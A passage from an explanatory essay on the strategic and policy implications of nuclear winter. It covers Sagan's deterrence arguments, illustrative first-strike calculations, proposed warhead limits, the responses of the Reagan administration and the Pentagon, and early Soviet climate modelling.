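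Disarmament would also remove the self-deterrence that Sagan described. Once one side could destroy nearly all of the other's silos with fewer warheads than the threshold, it could again launch a first strike without triggering nuclear winter. Sagan recognized this problem and wanted both countries to keep a retaliatory force that an attacker could not destroy. Below the threshold, peace would again depend on fear of retaliation. He accepted less protection against deliberate attack in exchange for protection against accidents, which is worthwhile if accidents are the more likely cause of nuclear war.

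### A first strike in numbers

The following example is purely illustrative, and its units are arbitrary. Suppose a first strike would save the attacker 40 units of damage by destroying missiles that might otherwise land on its territory, and a nuclear winter would cost it 60. If the strike brings on a winter with probability p, the attacker's expected gain is

40 − 60p

which is positive only while p is below two thirds. At a probability of one half the attacker gains 10 units, and at nine tenths it loses 14.

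The probability depends on how many warheads the attacker uses and what it believes about the threshold. The table compares an attacker who knows the threshold is 1,000 warheads, one who thinks it is equally likely to lie anywhere between 500 and 2,000, and a sceptic who puts the chance of nuclear winter at 10 percent whatever the size of the attack. For simplicity, it assumes that every strike saves 40 units.

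| Warheads used | Threshold known to be 1,000 | Threshold anywhere from 500 to 2,000 | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | +40 | +24 | +34 |
| 1,100 | −20 | +16 | +34 |
| 1,600 | −20 | −4 | +34 |
| 2,200 | −20 | −20 | +34 |

An attacker who knows the threshold for nuclear winter is deterred from the larger attacks but not from those below 1,000 warheads. Uncertainty about the threshold makes the smallest strike less attractive and the next largest more attractive, and the attacker now breaks even at 1,500 warheads. Anyone who accepts Sagan's range would expect to lose by launching his smallest convincing first strike, which uses 2,200 warheads. An attacker who doubts the science attacks in every case, and will suffer the same cooling as everyone else if the scientists turn out to be right.

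Much depends on the figure of 60. A leader who thinks a nuclear winter would destroy the country might put the loss at 400, and then a 10 percent chance of it is enough to cancel the gain. If the winter would be mild and the loss less than 40, the strike produces a net gain even when the winter is certain. The scientific dispute over how severe the winter would be therefore matters to a strategist at least as much as the dispute over where a threshold lies.

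The calculation is different for a country deciding whether to retaliate, because the enemy's strike has already started the fires. Suppose a nuclear winter is already 90 percent likely and retaliation would raise this to 95 percent. The added expected loss is 5 percent of 60, or 3 units. There may be excellent moral reasons not to retaliate, but nuclear winter adds little to them, so the threat to retaliate against a massive attack remains about as believable as before.

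By the same reasoning, Sagan's nuclear winter argument works well against a surprise attack in quiet times, but much less well against a pre-emptive attack by a frightened government. A leader who is 80 percent sure that the enemy is about to launch, and who expects a nuclear winter whichever side goes first, already faces an 80 percent chance of winter by waiting. Striking first adds only 20 percentage points to that risk, or 12 units, and saves 40 units.

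### Fighting below the threshold

An attacker might use fewer warheads than the threshold for nuclear winter and hope that the victim would not dare to retaliate. If the threshold were known to be 1,000 warheads, a country hit by 900 would bring on a winter by firing 200 back. Sagan doubted that this would work. He thought a government that expected such an attack would plan to respond, either immediately against a few cities or massively some months later, when much of the smoke had cleared. Neither superpower could destroy the other's forces without crossing the threshold, because there were too many targets.

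In *Really Cold War*, a 1984 article in the Harvard Crimson, Weiner accepted the TTAPS findings and used them to argue for battlefield nuclear weapons. Weiner argued that NATO could use small ones against invading Soviet troops, and that neither side would risk escalating towards the threshold for nuclear winter. This would be difficult in the middle of a war, because both armies would have to know where the threshold was and keep count of each other's warheads. Sagan reported that most military planners thought even a small nuclear war almost impossible to contain.

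Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist who had advised Washington for 35 years, made a more careful reply in *Foreign Affairs* in 1985. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Winter and Twisted Logic*, he did not really dispute that enough warheads on enough flammable targets might freeze the world. He objected to people who used this possibility to defend a deterrent aimed only at cities, a threat he found morally repugnant. He thought nuclear war was much more likely to start with selective strikes on airfields or troop staging areas by a country trying to avoid defeat in a conventional war. The Soviet Union could carry out such strikes with small, accurate weapons that would raise little smoke. An American president who could only surrender or attack cities would be in a terrible position, which Soviet leaders might be tempted to exploit. Wohlstetter wanted the president to have precise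 conventional weapons and small nuclear ones.

Sagan had already considered the technology, and expected missiles that could land within 35 metres of a target on another continent. A one-kiloton warhead exploding two or three metres underground would dig a crater about 60 metres across, so even a warhead this small could destroy a silo. He was alarmed that several thousand of them might be used without causing a nuclear winter. In the illustrative calculation, the probability of winter would drop to nearly zero and the attacker would keep its full gain of 40. He called such warheads "the perfect post-TTAPS first-strike weapon", and foresaw a long changeover in which each side would have enough new weapons to frighten the other and enough old ones to ruin the climate. Freeman Dyson, a Princeton physicist, likewise feared that planners would respond to nuclear winter by building only warheads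 under 100 kilotons and trying to make war "safe" again.

Wohlstetter was right that the climate science does not require a country to threaten cities. But the 100-megaton case in TTAPS showed that smaller warheads reduce the climate risk only if they hit targets that do not burn well. His remedy therefore depends on both sides avoiding cities and refineries throughout a war, even when one side is losing.

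An American strategist had publicly proposed a treaty that would forbid attacks on cities and ban warheads above 300 or 400 kilotons. Sagan thought a targeting pledge might have some symbolic merit but saw no way to verify it, because even if inspectors arrived unannounced and read the coordinates stored in a missile, its owners could change them back an hour later.

### How much fear does nuclear winter add?

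Nuclear winter matters most to a leader who expects to escape retaliation, because leaders already had good reason to expect a nuclear war to destroy their countries. In the earlier illustration, suppose retaliation would do 100 units of damage to the attacker and is as likely as not. The expected loss of 50 exceeds the 40 units the strike would save, so a sensible leader would not attack even without the risk of a nuclear winter. If retaliation were only 10 percent likely, the strike would bring an expected net gain of 30 units without a winter, but a greater than 50 percent chance of winter would turn that gain into a loss.

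By 1983 few leaders could have expected a first strike to prevent serious retaliation. Sagan himself assumed that 10 to 40 percent of the victim's silos would survive, along with most of its submarines at sea and its airborne bombers. If a tenth of a 5,000-warhead arsenal survived, the victim could send 500 warheads against the attacker's cities, which would be appalling even without a nuclear winter. The prospect of nuclear winter therefore probably added little deterrence between the superpowers, although it could have added more if one of them had found a way to track submarines.

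Countries outside the likely war had more to learn from this research. *Resources* suggested that large agrarian countries such as China and India may have imagined that a nuclear war would devastate only the industrial world. Sagan warned that India, Brazil, Nigeria or Saudi Arabia could collapse without being bombed, and hoped that such countries would put pressure on the nuclear powers. The RAND paper *Some policy implications of nuclear winter* (Gertler, 1985) raised the possibility that the United States would need to intervene more often to keep the peace between other countries if a war between them could ruin American harvests.

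### The doomsday machine and the American umbrella

Sagan wrote that the superpowers had built a "Doomsday Machine" without noticing. Rueter and Kalil, in *Nuclear Strategy and Nuclear Winter*, trace the idea to *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) by Herman Kahn, a RAND strategist. Kahn imagined a device that could destroy all human life, connected to a computer that would set it off automatically if, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the United States. Its great advantage as a deterrent was that nobody would need the nerve to use it, but Kahn rejected it because a failure would kill everyone and nobody could intervene.

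Nuclear winter is somewhat like Kahn's doomsday machine, because the smoke would harm the aggressor even if nobody in the attacked country decided to retaliate. Like the machine, it deters only people who know about it and believe in it. Wohlstetter argued that if American leaders were known to believe in nuclear winter and Soviet leaders did not, the theory would restrain the wrong side.

Kahn's machine, however, would go off only after an enemy attack, and its owner could announce in advance what would trigger it. Smoke from nuclear warheads would be equally harmful whether a defender or an aggressor used them. If Soviet tanks invaded West Germany, an American president would have to start the catastrophe himself by responding with a large nuclear attack, and Soviet generals might reasonably doubt that he would.

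The nuclear winter findings were therefore a bigger problem for extended deterrence than for deterrence of an attack on the United States itself. Gertler saw the findings as another reason for NATO countries to doubt the American commitment to defend them. Weiner called a nuclear response to a conventional invasion "certain suicide", although he exempted small battlefield weapons.

The effect of nuclear winter on the likelihood of an invasion is hard to predict. To deter a Soviet attack, NATO only needed Soviet leaders to fear that a war in Germany might get out of hand, not to be certain that the United States would destroy itself to defend Hamburg. A nuclear winter would make such a war worse for the Soviet Union too. Both the American president and the Soviet leadership would have more to lose, so the net effect depends on which of them was more willing to gamble, which climate models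 cannot measure.

Gertler thought that the distinction between battlefield weapons and longer-range ones would disappear, presumably because smoke would affect the atmosphere regardless of the missile's range. He also expected the United States to rely more on advanced conventional weapons and on enhanced-radiation warheads, often called neutron bombs, which kill mainly by radiation and cause less blast and fire. This shift would have made NATO's threat more believable, but it would also have made nuclear weapons easier to use.

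Rueter and Kalil reviewed the debate in 1991 and found that hawks and doves had both used nuclear winter to support what they already wanted. Hawks, like the Pentagon, used it to argue for limited nuclear options, modern weapons and missile defence, while doves argued for mutual assured destruction, arms control or complete disarmament. This shows how little the climate findings could settle without further assumptions about how wars start and how leaders behave, though it does not make all the arguments equally good.

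### Self-assured destruction

Climate scientists revived Sagan's strategic argument when they returned to the subject in 2007. In *Self-assured destruction*, Robock and Toon (2012) argued that an attack by either Russia or the United States could be suicidal even after the reductions then planned under the New START treaty. They wanted treaties to limit arsenals according to the climatic damage the weapons could do. Existing treaties based their limits only on how many weapons a country needed to destroy its opponent's forces, and planners treated environmental effects as collateral damage. Physics Today's *Environmental consequences of nuclear war* argued that an earlier treaty's limits could leave only about 6 percent of the 70,000 warheads that existed in 1986, but would not reduce the environmental danger in proportion. Six percent is about 4,200 warheads, more than twice the top of Sagan's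 range.

If the more severe climate models are right, a very large attack can fairly be called "suicidal," but the word does not fit the effect on the United States of the smaller wars that Robock and Toon also considered. For a war in which India and Pakistan each used 50 Hiroshima-sized bombs, they cited a fall in farm output of about 20 percent for four years in parts of the United States and China. Americans could get through that by eating some of the grain they now export or feed to animals, although people in countries that buy the grain might starve.

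*A National Pragmatic Safety Limit for Nuclear Weapons*, by Joshua Pearce and David Denkenberger, proposes a limit of about 100 warheads per country. In their model, the United States could use 100 weapons against an enemy that did not retaliate without any American starving, if Americans cooperated and shared resources. If it used 1,000, about 140,000 Americans would die.

That is a dreadful number, but it is roughly one American in 2,300. A president who believed that an enemy was about to kill tens of millions might accept it. In the earlier calculation, the harm from the winter would be far below the 40 units saved, so even a certain winter would not stop the attack. The model's assumptions about cooperation are optimistic, and the real toll could be much higher. Still, Pearce and Denkenberger's limit rests on a judgement about what a decent government should tolerate, so it does not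 show that a desperate government would be deterred from using 101 warheads, or even 1,000.

In *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective*, Tegmark (2015) allowed each country up to 200 weapons. He argued that the prospect of losing its 200 largest cities would already deter a potential attacker about as much as anything could, so more weapons would increase the danger to humanity and add almost no deterrence. He acknowledged that 200 was already at or above the number that could cause a catastrophic cold spell.

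### Baum's search for a substitute

Baum (2015), in *Winter-Safe Deterrence*, set the limit much lower, at about 50 Hiroshima-sized weapons for the entire world. Pearce and Denkenberger's rule would allow the nine nuclear-armed countries 900 warheads in total, and Tegmark's would allow 1,800. Baum chose such a low figure because he wanted to make a permanent collapse of civilisation very unlikely, and he thought nobody knew how much cold and hunger a modern society could survive. He proposed starting with a tiny arsenal and raising the limit if research ruled out the worst possibilities. Governments had instead built huge arsenals before they knew nuclear winter was possible.

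During the Cold War, a contributor to a National Academies publication similarly complained that strategists assumed the best possible case about the effects of nuclear war until someone unambiguously proved that a worse one was probable.

Baum expected nuclear-armed governments to insist on keeping some deterrent, so he looked for weapons that could deter an enemy without causing nuclear winter. He called this "winter-safe deterrence". He thought the most promising options were neutron bombs exploded at altitude, nuclear explosions high enough to disable electrical equipment without burning cities, and biological weapons that do not spread from person to person, such as anthrax and ricin.

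The biological proposal drew most of the criticism. Gregory Koblentz, a biological weapons specialist at George Mason University, wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that Baum was proposing to start a global biological arms race and had uncritically accepted a myth about what such weapons could do. A deterrent has to persuade an enemy in advance, and the effects of an anthrax attack are harder to predict than those of a nuclear warhead because they depend on the wind, the supply of antibiotics and how quickly doctors notice. Baum later conceded in *Debate Page* that biological weapons were "not so promising after all".

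A country can reduce the danger to itself by giving up some destructive power, but deterrence has rested on that same power. Submarines carrying a few dozen warheads might be enough to deter a nuclear attack on their owner. They would be much less useful for other purposes governments have given nuclear weapons, such as destroying an enemy's missiles or protecting a distant ally.

### Cooperation when nobody knows the limit

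The economist Scott Barrett, writing about global warming, has studied why governments might cross a dangerous threshold that all of them want to avoid. His reasoning also applies to nuclear arsenals. In another purely illustrative case, two rivals together own 1,000 warheads and expect any war between them to use every one. Each would gain 5 units of security by building 100 more warheads, and each would lose 60 units in a nuclear winter.

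If both countries know that the threshold is just above 1,000, neither will build, because the builder would gain 5 and lose 60. If the threshold may instead lie anywhere between 500 and 2,000, a hundred extra warheads raise the probability of winter by one fifteenth, an expected loss of 4 units for each country. A country that builds gains 5 and loses 4, so both build. Each then loses 8 in total, which leaves it worse off than when it started even if it keeps its gain of 5.

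In laboratory experiments published in 2012, Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg found much the same pattern among people playing for money. Players were very likely to cooperate to avoid the catastrophe when they knew the threshold for it, but cooperation collapsed when they did not. Uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be reduced cooperation far less. The experiments are only suggestive about arms control, because governments have diplomats, inspectors and a long history of dealing with one another.

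Sagan thought that prudent leaders should assume a threshold below the bottom of his range, and Baum's limit of 50 weapons applies the same caution. This advice would be sound if one party controlled all the world's warheads, but rivals may each prefer to leave the caution to the other. Better science would not necessarily solve this problem, because if the harm simply increases with every burning city, there is no threshold to find. Rivals would then have to negotiate a limit and check that the other side was keeping to it, as the superpowers had been doing with missile launchers since the 1970s.

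## How did American officials respond?

Government scientists were studying nuclear winter before most of the public had heard of it. In August 1983, four months before *Science* published TTAPS, a team at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, which designs nuclear weapons, finished an internal study of how a war with the Soviet Union would affect the atmosphere. According to *Investigating the Climate Impacts of Nuclear War* (Burr, 2024), the team, which included the climate modeller Michael MacCracken, considered a war in which about 6,300 warheads exploded with a total yield of 5,300 megatons. They assumed that 13,000 Tg of fuel would burn in cities and forests, and calculated that the smoke could cut the light reaching the ground in the Northern Hemisphere by 90 percent or more and cool continental areas by up to 30°C.

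The 30 degrees was an upper limit. The average drop over all the land in the hemisphere was 5 to 10°C, much milder than in TTAPS, even though the Livermore team assumed about two and a half times as much burning fuel as the TTAPS team would settle on in 1990. The Livermore team also expected 20 to 30 percent less rain over the cooled land. They acknowledged that their assumption that rain and wind would remove smoke as they do in an undisturbed atmosphere "was clearly not valid", but they had no computer model that could do better.

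The study is useful mainly as evidence of what officials could have known. By the end of that summer, the Energy Department's own weapons laboratory had broadly agreed with Sagan and his colleagues, so the department had little reason to attribute the idea to antinuclear politics. The study was not an independent confirmation of TTAPS, because the TTAPS scientists had been circulating a longer draft since March and the Livermore team compared its results with theirs.

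Specialists at the Pentagon were also worried. In February 1984 the Defense Nuclear Agency prepared a briefing on the global effects of nuclear war, with a chart that listed "atmospheric trauma" from smoke and cooling. The agency saw "serious potential for severe consequences" for the weather and climate. The nuclear weapons adviser to Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, said that his department and scientists in general "ought to be a bit chagrined" at having overlooked smoke. But Pollack and Toon, who co-wrote the TTAPS paper and worked for NASA, came under some pressure there not to present their findings.

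### Reagan and Teller

President Reagan seems to have accepted the basic idea of nuclear winter. At a press conference in February 1985, he mentioned Tambora, a volcano whose eruption in 1815 cooled the Earth and caused famines, and asked "what are we talking about with the whole nuclear exchange". That remark alone is weak evidence of his beliefs, but according to researchers at Johns Hopkins APL, he also used nuclear winter to justify the Strategic Defense Initiative, a programme he launched in 1983 to research ways of shooting down missiles in flight. Sagan had used the same findings to argue for dismantling most of the warheads.

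Edward Teller was Livermore's founder and a leading promoter of the Initiative. Forty years earlier, during the Manhattan Project, he had raised the fear that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but he had never thought of the effect of smoke on the climate. Burr reports that TTAPS surprised him and that he looked for ways to refute or weaken it. He criticised the theory in *Nature*, with help from Livermore staff, but conceded that the "possibility of nuclear winter has not been excluded". MacCracken, who had taken his doctorate under Teller, continued the calculations. In 1985 he still expected "relatively large decreases in temperature", though perhaps not a deep freeze.

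Some supporters of arms control also criticized TTAPS. George Rathjens of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology attacked its methods and conclusions and thought it was published too soon.

### Weinberger's report to Congress

In 1984 Congress ordered Defence Secretary Weinberger to assess the science, work out what it implied for targeting, procurement, arms control and civil defence, and explain how he would use the results in policy. He replied in March 1985 with a 17-page report. It used the phrase "nuclear winter" almost only when discussing the Soviet Union, and otherwise preferred "climatic effects".

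He conceded much of the science. He reported "fairly general agreement" that smoke and dust from a major attack could behave roughly as the theory described, although nobody could say how cold it would get. He quoted a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, as finding that an outcome with no long-term effects was "no more excluded by what we know now" than months of freezing. He also acknowledged that the milder climatic effects might threaten survival on a scale similar to the other horrors of nuclear war.

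None of this led him to change the policy. In his preface he recalled that officials had assessed newly discovered global effects of nuclear war several times before, and had concluded each time that the basic policy was sound. This may be because the policy was robust, or because nobody in the department was prepared to conclude otherwise.

Weinberger then went through his department's existing programmes and explained how each would help.

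| Existing programme | How Weinberger said it would help |
|---|---|
| Deterrence | It prevents the war, and so the smoke |
| Modernised nuclear forces | Accurate weapons need less yield; better communications reduce the pressure to fire early |
| Limited strike options | They might keep a war small, and planners could adjust them to reduce the climatic danger |
| Arms reduction proposals | They strengthen deterrence and leave fewer weapons to explode if it fails |
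| Strategic Defense Initiative | It destroys warheads before they reach their targets |
| Advanced conventional weapons | They replace some nuclear weapons |

He acknowledged that the government had begun these policies "before such effects were under investigation", but said the possibility of climatic effects made some of them more urgent, in particular the shift to more accurate, smaller and non-nuclear weapons. He proposed nothing new because he thought the science was too immature to show which changes would reduce the danger. For example, a warhead set to explode closer to the ground might light a smaller fire, but the extra fallout could do more harm than the avoided smoke would have done.

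American weapons had indeed been getting smaller. Weinberger reported that over some 20 years the United States had cut its stockpile by about 30 percent and its total yield by nearly a factor of four, so the average weapon was a little over a third as powerful as before. A less powerful warhead sets fire to a smaller area, so this should have reduced the smoke if the targets stayed the same. But the 100-megaton case in TTAPS had shown that smaller warheads would not help much if they were used on cities.

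Weinberger said of cities that American strategy "consciously does not target population". *Nuclear Winter* (1986), a report by the General Accounting Office, which investigated the government for Congress, pointed out that the Defense Department had not addressed how many of its targets lay in or near urban industrial areas. Weinberger wrote that deterrence required threatening the military, political and economic assets that Soviet leaders valued most. Many such assets, including ministries and rail yards, are in cities, so strikes on them could set fire to much of Moscow even if planners did not target civilians.

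The arms proposals were too modest to remove the danger. The administration proposed limiting each side to 5,000 ballistic missile warheads, a cut of about a third. That would have left 10,000 in total, about the number exploded in the TTAPS base case, plus the weapons carried by bombers. Weinberger admitted that any reductions achievable in the near term were unlikely to make a large nuclear war much less destructive. He also cited climatic effects in arguing against a nuclear freeze, the popular proposal that both superpowers stop building new weapons, because it would halt the development of more discriminating ones.

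Weinberger wrote that even a single layer of missile defences might do more to protect the atmosphere than any arms reductions the Soviet Union was likely to accept soon. Critics expected the Soviet Union to respond by building more missiles. He answered that it had quadrupled its weapons since the 1972 treaty restricting missile defences, even though the United States had left itself undefended against them. But American defences would stop only Soviet warheads. Unless the Soviet Union had defences too, American warheads would still burn Soviet targets, and the smoke would drift over American farms.

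Weinberger did not discuss that danger in the report. He considered whether fear of the climate effects might deter Soviet leaders, but not whether it should also deter American leaders. He sensibly declined to rely on Soviet fear because nobody could know what Soviet leaders believed.

Congress was dissatisfied and ordered him to answer the same questions again by March 1986.

### What the planners counted

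A blunter report became public in September 1985, after a newspaper obtained it under the Freedom of Information Act. The Palomar Corporation, a private consulting firm, had spent a year studying the policy implications of nuclear winter for the Defense Nuclear Agency and presented its findings in the 73-page *Implications of the nuclear winter thesis* (Palomar Corp., 1985). According to the Los Angeles Times' *Report Warns Pentagon of Perils of a Nuclear Winter*, Palomar found that American planners "do not consider the smoke-and-dust-creating potentials" of their targets or of the warheads they would explode over them.

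Palomar warned that the country's limited nuclear options might lose their credibility if using them could cause a nuclear winter that threatened American survival, even with no explosions on American soil. Weinberger had passed over this question. At RAND, Gertler had already raised similar doubts about the promise to defend NATO.

Some of Palomar's other points were awkward for existing programmes. Small missiles with a single low-yield warhead might be more useful than the new MX missile, which carried ten warheads. Smoke and dust high in the atmosphere might blind the sensors that a missile defence would need. Weinberger was also counting on being able to end a war before it grew, but smoke could make that harder by hiding the damage from both sides.

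Palomar also thought nuclear winter might make a "decapitating" attack more tempting. An attacker needs far fewer warheads to destroy an enemy's command centres than to destroy its missile silos, so it might hope to stay below the threshold for causing a nuclear winter. Moves to avoid a nuclear winter could therefore make a crisis more dangerous. Palomar advised that if only an enormous war could cause a nuclear winter, planners could largely ignore it because the immediate destruction would already be so great.

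The Defense Nuclear Agency said the study did not represent official policy but that it would consider the findings. The Air Force's university produced its own study, and the department did not act on that one either.

In March 1986 the General Accounting Office reported that nuclear winter had not led the military to issue or plan any new guidance, according to an official on the plans and policy staff under the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The official said planners counted only the damage from the immediate blast when they estimated what nuclear weapons would do to a target. This meant they were still leaving out fire, as Kistiakowsky had complained in 1960, and were not considering smoke either.

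The White House science office thought a serious assessment of policy was still four or five years away. It objected that the auditors were giving the theory more credit than it deserved by discussing policy at all. It asked them to change the tenor of their report, but they refused.

### The research budget

The money officials spent on nuclear winter research is a fair measure of how urgently they wanted better science. Weinberger reported that his department had spent $400,000 in fiscal 1983, $1.1 million in 1984 and $1.5 million in 1985, and planned to spend $2.5 million in 1986. The Energy Department was spending about $2 million a year. The General Accounting Office put spending by all the agencies at $3.5 million in 1985 and projected $5.5 million for 1986. The agencies took the money from their other activities.

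The government's own planning committee had considered much larger sums, up to $14 million for 1986 and up to $50 million in new money over five years. The difference mattered most for research on large fires, the source of some of the biggest uncertainties. Observing a single large fire from the air could cost between $400,000 and $1 million, and some scientists doubted that the approved budget could support useful work of this kind. The 1986 programme also did not include research on crops and ecosystems, and it had no full-time manager, although the scientists who drafted the plan had asked for one.

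The government gave uncertainty as its reason for waiting, which was a good reason to reduce that uncertainty quickly, but it chose a slower research programme than its own experts had offered. More money would not have settled every question, and the budget did pay for substantial work, including some of the three-dimensional climate models that corrected TTAPS. The Air Force also ran its own study, begun in early 1984, which Muench, Banta and colleagues (1988) published as *An Assessment of Global Atmospheric Effects of a Major Nuclear Conflict*.

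### Food and civil defence

In 1988 the White House science office and the Agriculture Department published a review by farm scientists of the SCOPE volume on agriculture. The panel ran its own simulations of maize and soybeans, using crop models developed after SCOPE did its work. It agreed that even brief cooling of 5 to 15°C could destroy crops across the northern mid-latitudes for at least one growing season (Committee on Interagency Radiation Research and Policy Coordination, *Review of SCOPE 28 Report on Environmental Consequences of Nuclear War*, 1988).

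The panel thought SCOPE had been too optimistic about food production. Modern farms depend on fuel, fertiliser, pesticides, irrigation dams, railways and markets, and a nuclear war would wreck all of these. Food production might fall almost to zero even if the climate did not change, so the panel warned that SCOPE's worst case could be "a gross underestimation".

Reagan's science adviser, William Graham, passed the review on with a cautious letter. He wrote that the panel had found SCOPE's methods sound, but that this was not an endorsement of its conclusions, and that scientists had since acknowledged faults in the data. He was right that the panel had not checked how cold it would get, but he was less fair about the crops. The panel's chairman had written that the panel was "in general agreement" with SCOPE about how such cold would affect them.

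That warning applies to a country that has been bombed. An attacker that escaped retaliation would still have its dams and railways, and the cold would be the main threat to its harvest.

These findings were probably most relevant to civil defence planners. Palomar had warned that moving people from cities to the countryside would not necessarily improve their long-term chances of survival. They might need shelter, fuel and food for months, but existing plans provided for only days or weeks. The Federal Emergency Management Agency told Weinberger that changing its policies would be impractical until the science improved, and its spokesman said in 1985 that it had "not gone into the long-range implications".

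Oak Ridge National Laboratory's 1988 report on nuclear winter and civil defence was more reassuring. It noted that both superpowers kept at least a year's food in reserve, and that the Soviet Union would probably suffer more because it lay farther north and had less productive farms. The reserves make it reasonable to think that many Americans could survive a lost harvest, but the grain would have to reach them across a war-damaged country, which the laboratory called a formidable problem.

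### The case for leaving policy alone

The officials had a better case than their critics often acknowledged. The estimates were changing so fast that a government that had redesigned its forces around the temperatures published in 1983 would have had to reconsider by 1986. The United States also could not remove the danger by itself, and deep cuts to its nuclear arsenal might have encouraged an enemy to start a conventional war, which could then have turned nuclear.

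Scouras and colleagues add a reason that officials seldom give in public. The side that seems more afraid of nuclear winter is at a disadvantage in a crisis, because its opponent can take greater risks and expect it to back down. An American president who announced that a large nuclear attack would starve his own country would cast doubt on his threat to retaliate. Wohlstetter had made a similar point about what happens when only one side believes in nuclear winter.

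These are good reasons not to cut the arsenal unilaterally or show fear publicly, but they do not explain why planners left smoke out of their calculations. The planners could have estimated it in secret, without giving up a warhead or admitting anything to Moscow. They could then have chosen between two ways of disabling the same air force by picking the one that burned fewer refineries. Even a rough estimate with a tenfold error would have been enough to judge which of two attacks was likely to make more smoke.

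Weinberger's reliance on uncertainty has a similar weakness. If the Defense Science Board's task force was right that science could not rule out either extreme, then a plan that assumed no smoke was as much a guess as one that assumed months of frost, and more dangerous if wrong. The Johns Hopkins APL researchers add that governments are legally and morally obliged to consider the full consequences of their weapons, and find it hard to imagine a military objective that would justify billions of deaths among people not involved in the war.

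### Nuclear winter in American planning since the Cold War

No public document shows that the United States changed its targets because of nuclear winter. The decline in yields that Weinberger described began well before 1983. There is no sign of new civil defence plans either.

Official interest faded in the early 1990s. The Johns Hopkins APL researchers attribute this mainly to the end of the Cold War, but also to disagreement over what to do, unresolved scientific questions and the belief that the scientists were pursuing a political agenda. They doubt that the end of the Cold War explains it fully, because official interest has mostly not recovered even though tension with Russia and China has returned. In the 1980s the Defense Nuclear Agency, the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation paid for much of the research. Much of the recent funding has come from other sources,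 including a Swiss government task force, an association of Swedish physicians and the American funder Open Philanthropy.

The National Nuclear Security Administration, which runs the American weapons laboratories, funded the Los Alamos and Livermore studies of 2018 and 2020, and Congress ordered the review that the National Academies completed in 2025. But funding research does not mean that war planners use the findings. Scouras and his co-authors describe American practice as "intentionally ignoring" nuclear winter, and say that many military and political leaders who think about it at all regard it as a Cold War theory that scientists disproved long ago. In 2023, a National Academies committee quoted by the energy writer Alice Friedemann reported that, to its knowledge, the government had not studied the consequences of soot extensively.

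The public record may be incomplete. The Johns Hopkins APL researchers did not search for classified studies, although they knew of no significant ones. The Reagan Library's *Nuclear Winter or the Effects of a Nuclear War* (2021) lists folders on the subject from the White House science adviser and the National Security Council, and notes that archivists may still be withholding some of the papers. Officials may also have worried privately and kept quiet to avoid weakening deterrence. That would explain their confident public statements, but not why planners were still counting only blast more than two years after TTAPS, since they could have changed that without telling anyone.

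## How did Soviet scientists and officials respond?

Soviet scientists and officials publicly embraced the theory of nuclear winter much more readily than American officials did. In 1983 Soviet modellers reported more severe cooling than TTAPS had, and Soviet speakers soon told foreign audiences that any nuclear war could end the human race. But the Soviet Union kept building missiles, and it is hard to tell what its leaders privately believed, because most of the evidence comes from public speeches, the memories of scientists who took part, and two American studies written for the intelligence services and the Pentagon.

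### Velikhov and the Computing Centre

Yevgeny Velikhov, a fusion physicist and a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, sponsored the research. In 1983 he gave the work to the Academy's Computing Centre in Moscow, where Nikita Moiseyev was deputy director and Vladimir Aleksandrov ran the climate modelling laboratory.

Hydromet, the state weather service, had more experienced climate scientists, but the Computing Centre had Aleksandrov's American contacts. Aleksandrov was a mathematician whose superiors had moved him from gas dynamics to climatology in 1976. According to the CIA assessment of December 1984, he worked in the United States in 1978, 1980 and 1982 under a scientific exchange agreement, and used a Cray-1 supercomputer at the National Center for Atmospheric Research. He also obtained two versions of a global atmosphere model, which Hydromet had been unable to do. In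 the Pulitzer Center's *A Scientific Thaw During the Cold War* (2016), the Livermore modeller Michael MacCracken remembers him as a gregarious house guest who read Pushkin to MacCracken's son's class.

In April 1983 Aleksandrov attended the meeting in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where the TTAPS scientists first showed their results to other researchers. By August he had a printed report in English to present at a seminar on nuclear war in Erice, Sicily. CIA analysts thought this speed highly unusual, because slow computers and even a lack of computer paper normally made such work take years in the Soviet Union.

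Goure's 1985 study for the Defense Nuclear Agency, *Soviet Exploitation of the "Nuclear Winter" Hypothesis*, drew on Soviet publications and his own conversations at Erice. Aleksandrov told him there that he had accepted his post reluctantly, and that his team had some 20 mathematicians and computer scientists "and not a single meteorologist".

### A borrowed model with three times the smoke

Aleksandrov and his colleague Georgy Stenchikov used a three-dimensional model, which, unlike the one-dimensional TTAPS model, could represent continents, oceans and winds. The atmospheric part was an American design that RAND had documented in 1971. It divided the air into two layers and the globe into cells of 12 degrees of latitude by 15 degrees of longitude, so about eight cells covered the mainland United States. The two men joined it to a simple model of the upper ocean. Simulating one year took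 about 40 hours on their Soviet computer, and Aleksandrov estimated that a Cray-1 would have needed eight minutes.

Aleksandrov and Stenchikov simulated smoke and dust appearing instantly across the Northern Hemisphere by changing the optical properties of the air in their model, then calculated the resulting temperatures and winds. Forty days into the simulation, it was about 40°C colder over the United States. Western models that included the oceans were giving drops of around 10°C. A Soviet mathematics journal received a short Russian account of the experiment in September 1983 and published it as *Об одном вычислительном эксперименте, моделирующем климатические последствия ядерной войны* (Aleksandrov and Stenchikov, 1984), or "On a computational experiment modelling the climatic consequences of nuclear war".

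Most of the difference came from the smoke. The CIA's analysts estimated that the Soviet input was roughly equivalent to 700 Tg of smoke, three times the 225 Tg in the TTAPS base case and slightly more than the top of the National Research Council's plausible range. Aleksandrov and Stenchikov said their figures came from the American scenarios. But they treated dust as dark as smoke and assumed that the two together absorbed all the sunlight, whereas the analysts considered 50 to 70 percent more reasonable.

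Counting scattered light as absorbed light could produce the whole excess. The TTAPS smoke had a total optical depth of about 4.4, but absorption supplied only about 1.4 of this. A model that treats the full 4.4 as absorption makes the smoke about 3.1 times too dark (4.4/1.4), so 225 Tg of smoke has the effect of about 700 Tg. The fraction of light that escapes absorption falls from about 25 percent (e^(−1.4)) to about 1 percent (e^(−4.4)).

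The model also predicted that sun-warmed smoke would heat high mountains and plateaus such as Tibet, melting their glaciers and flooding the frozen lowlands. American scientists were sceptical. Richard Turco, the lead author of TTAPS, called the Soviet work "a primitive rendition of an obsolete US model". He and Starley Thompson later reportedly took back their harshest criticisms and said the Soviet model had the same weaknesses as all the others.

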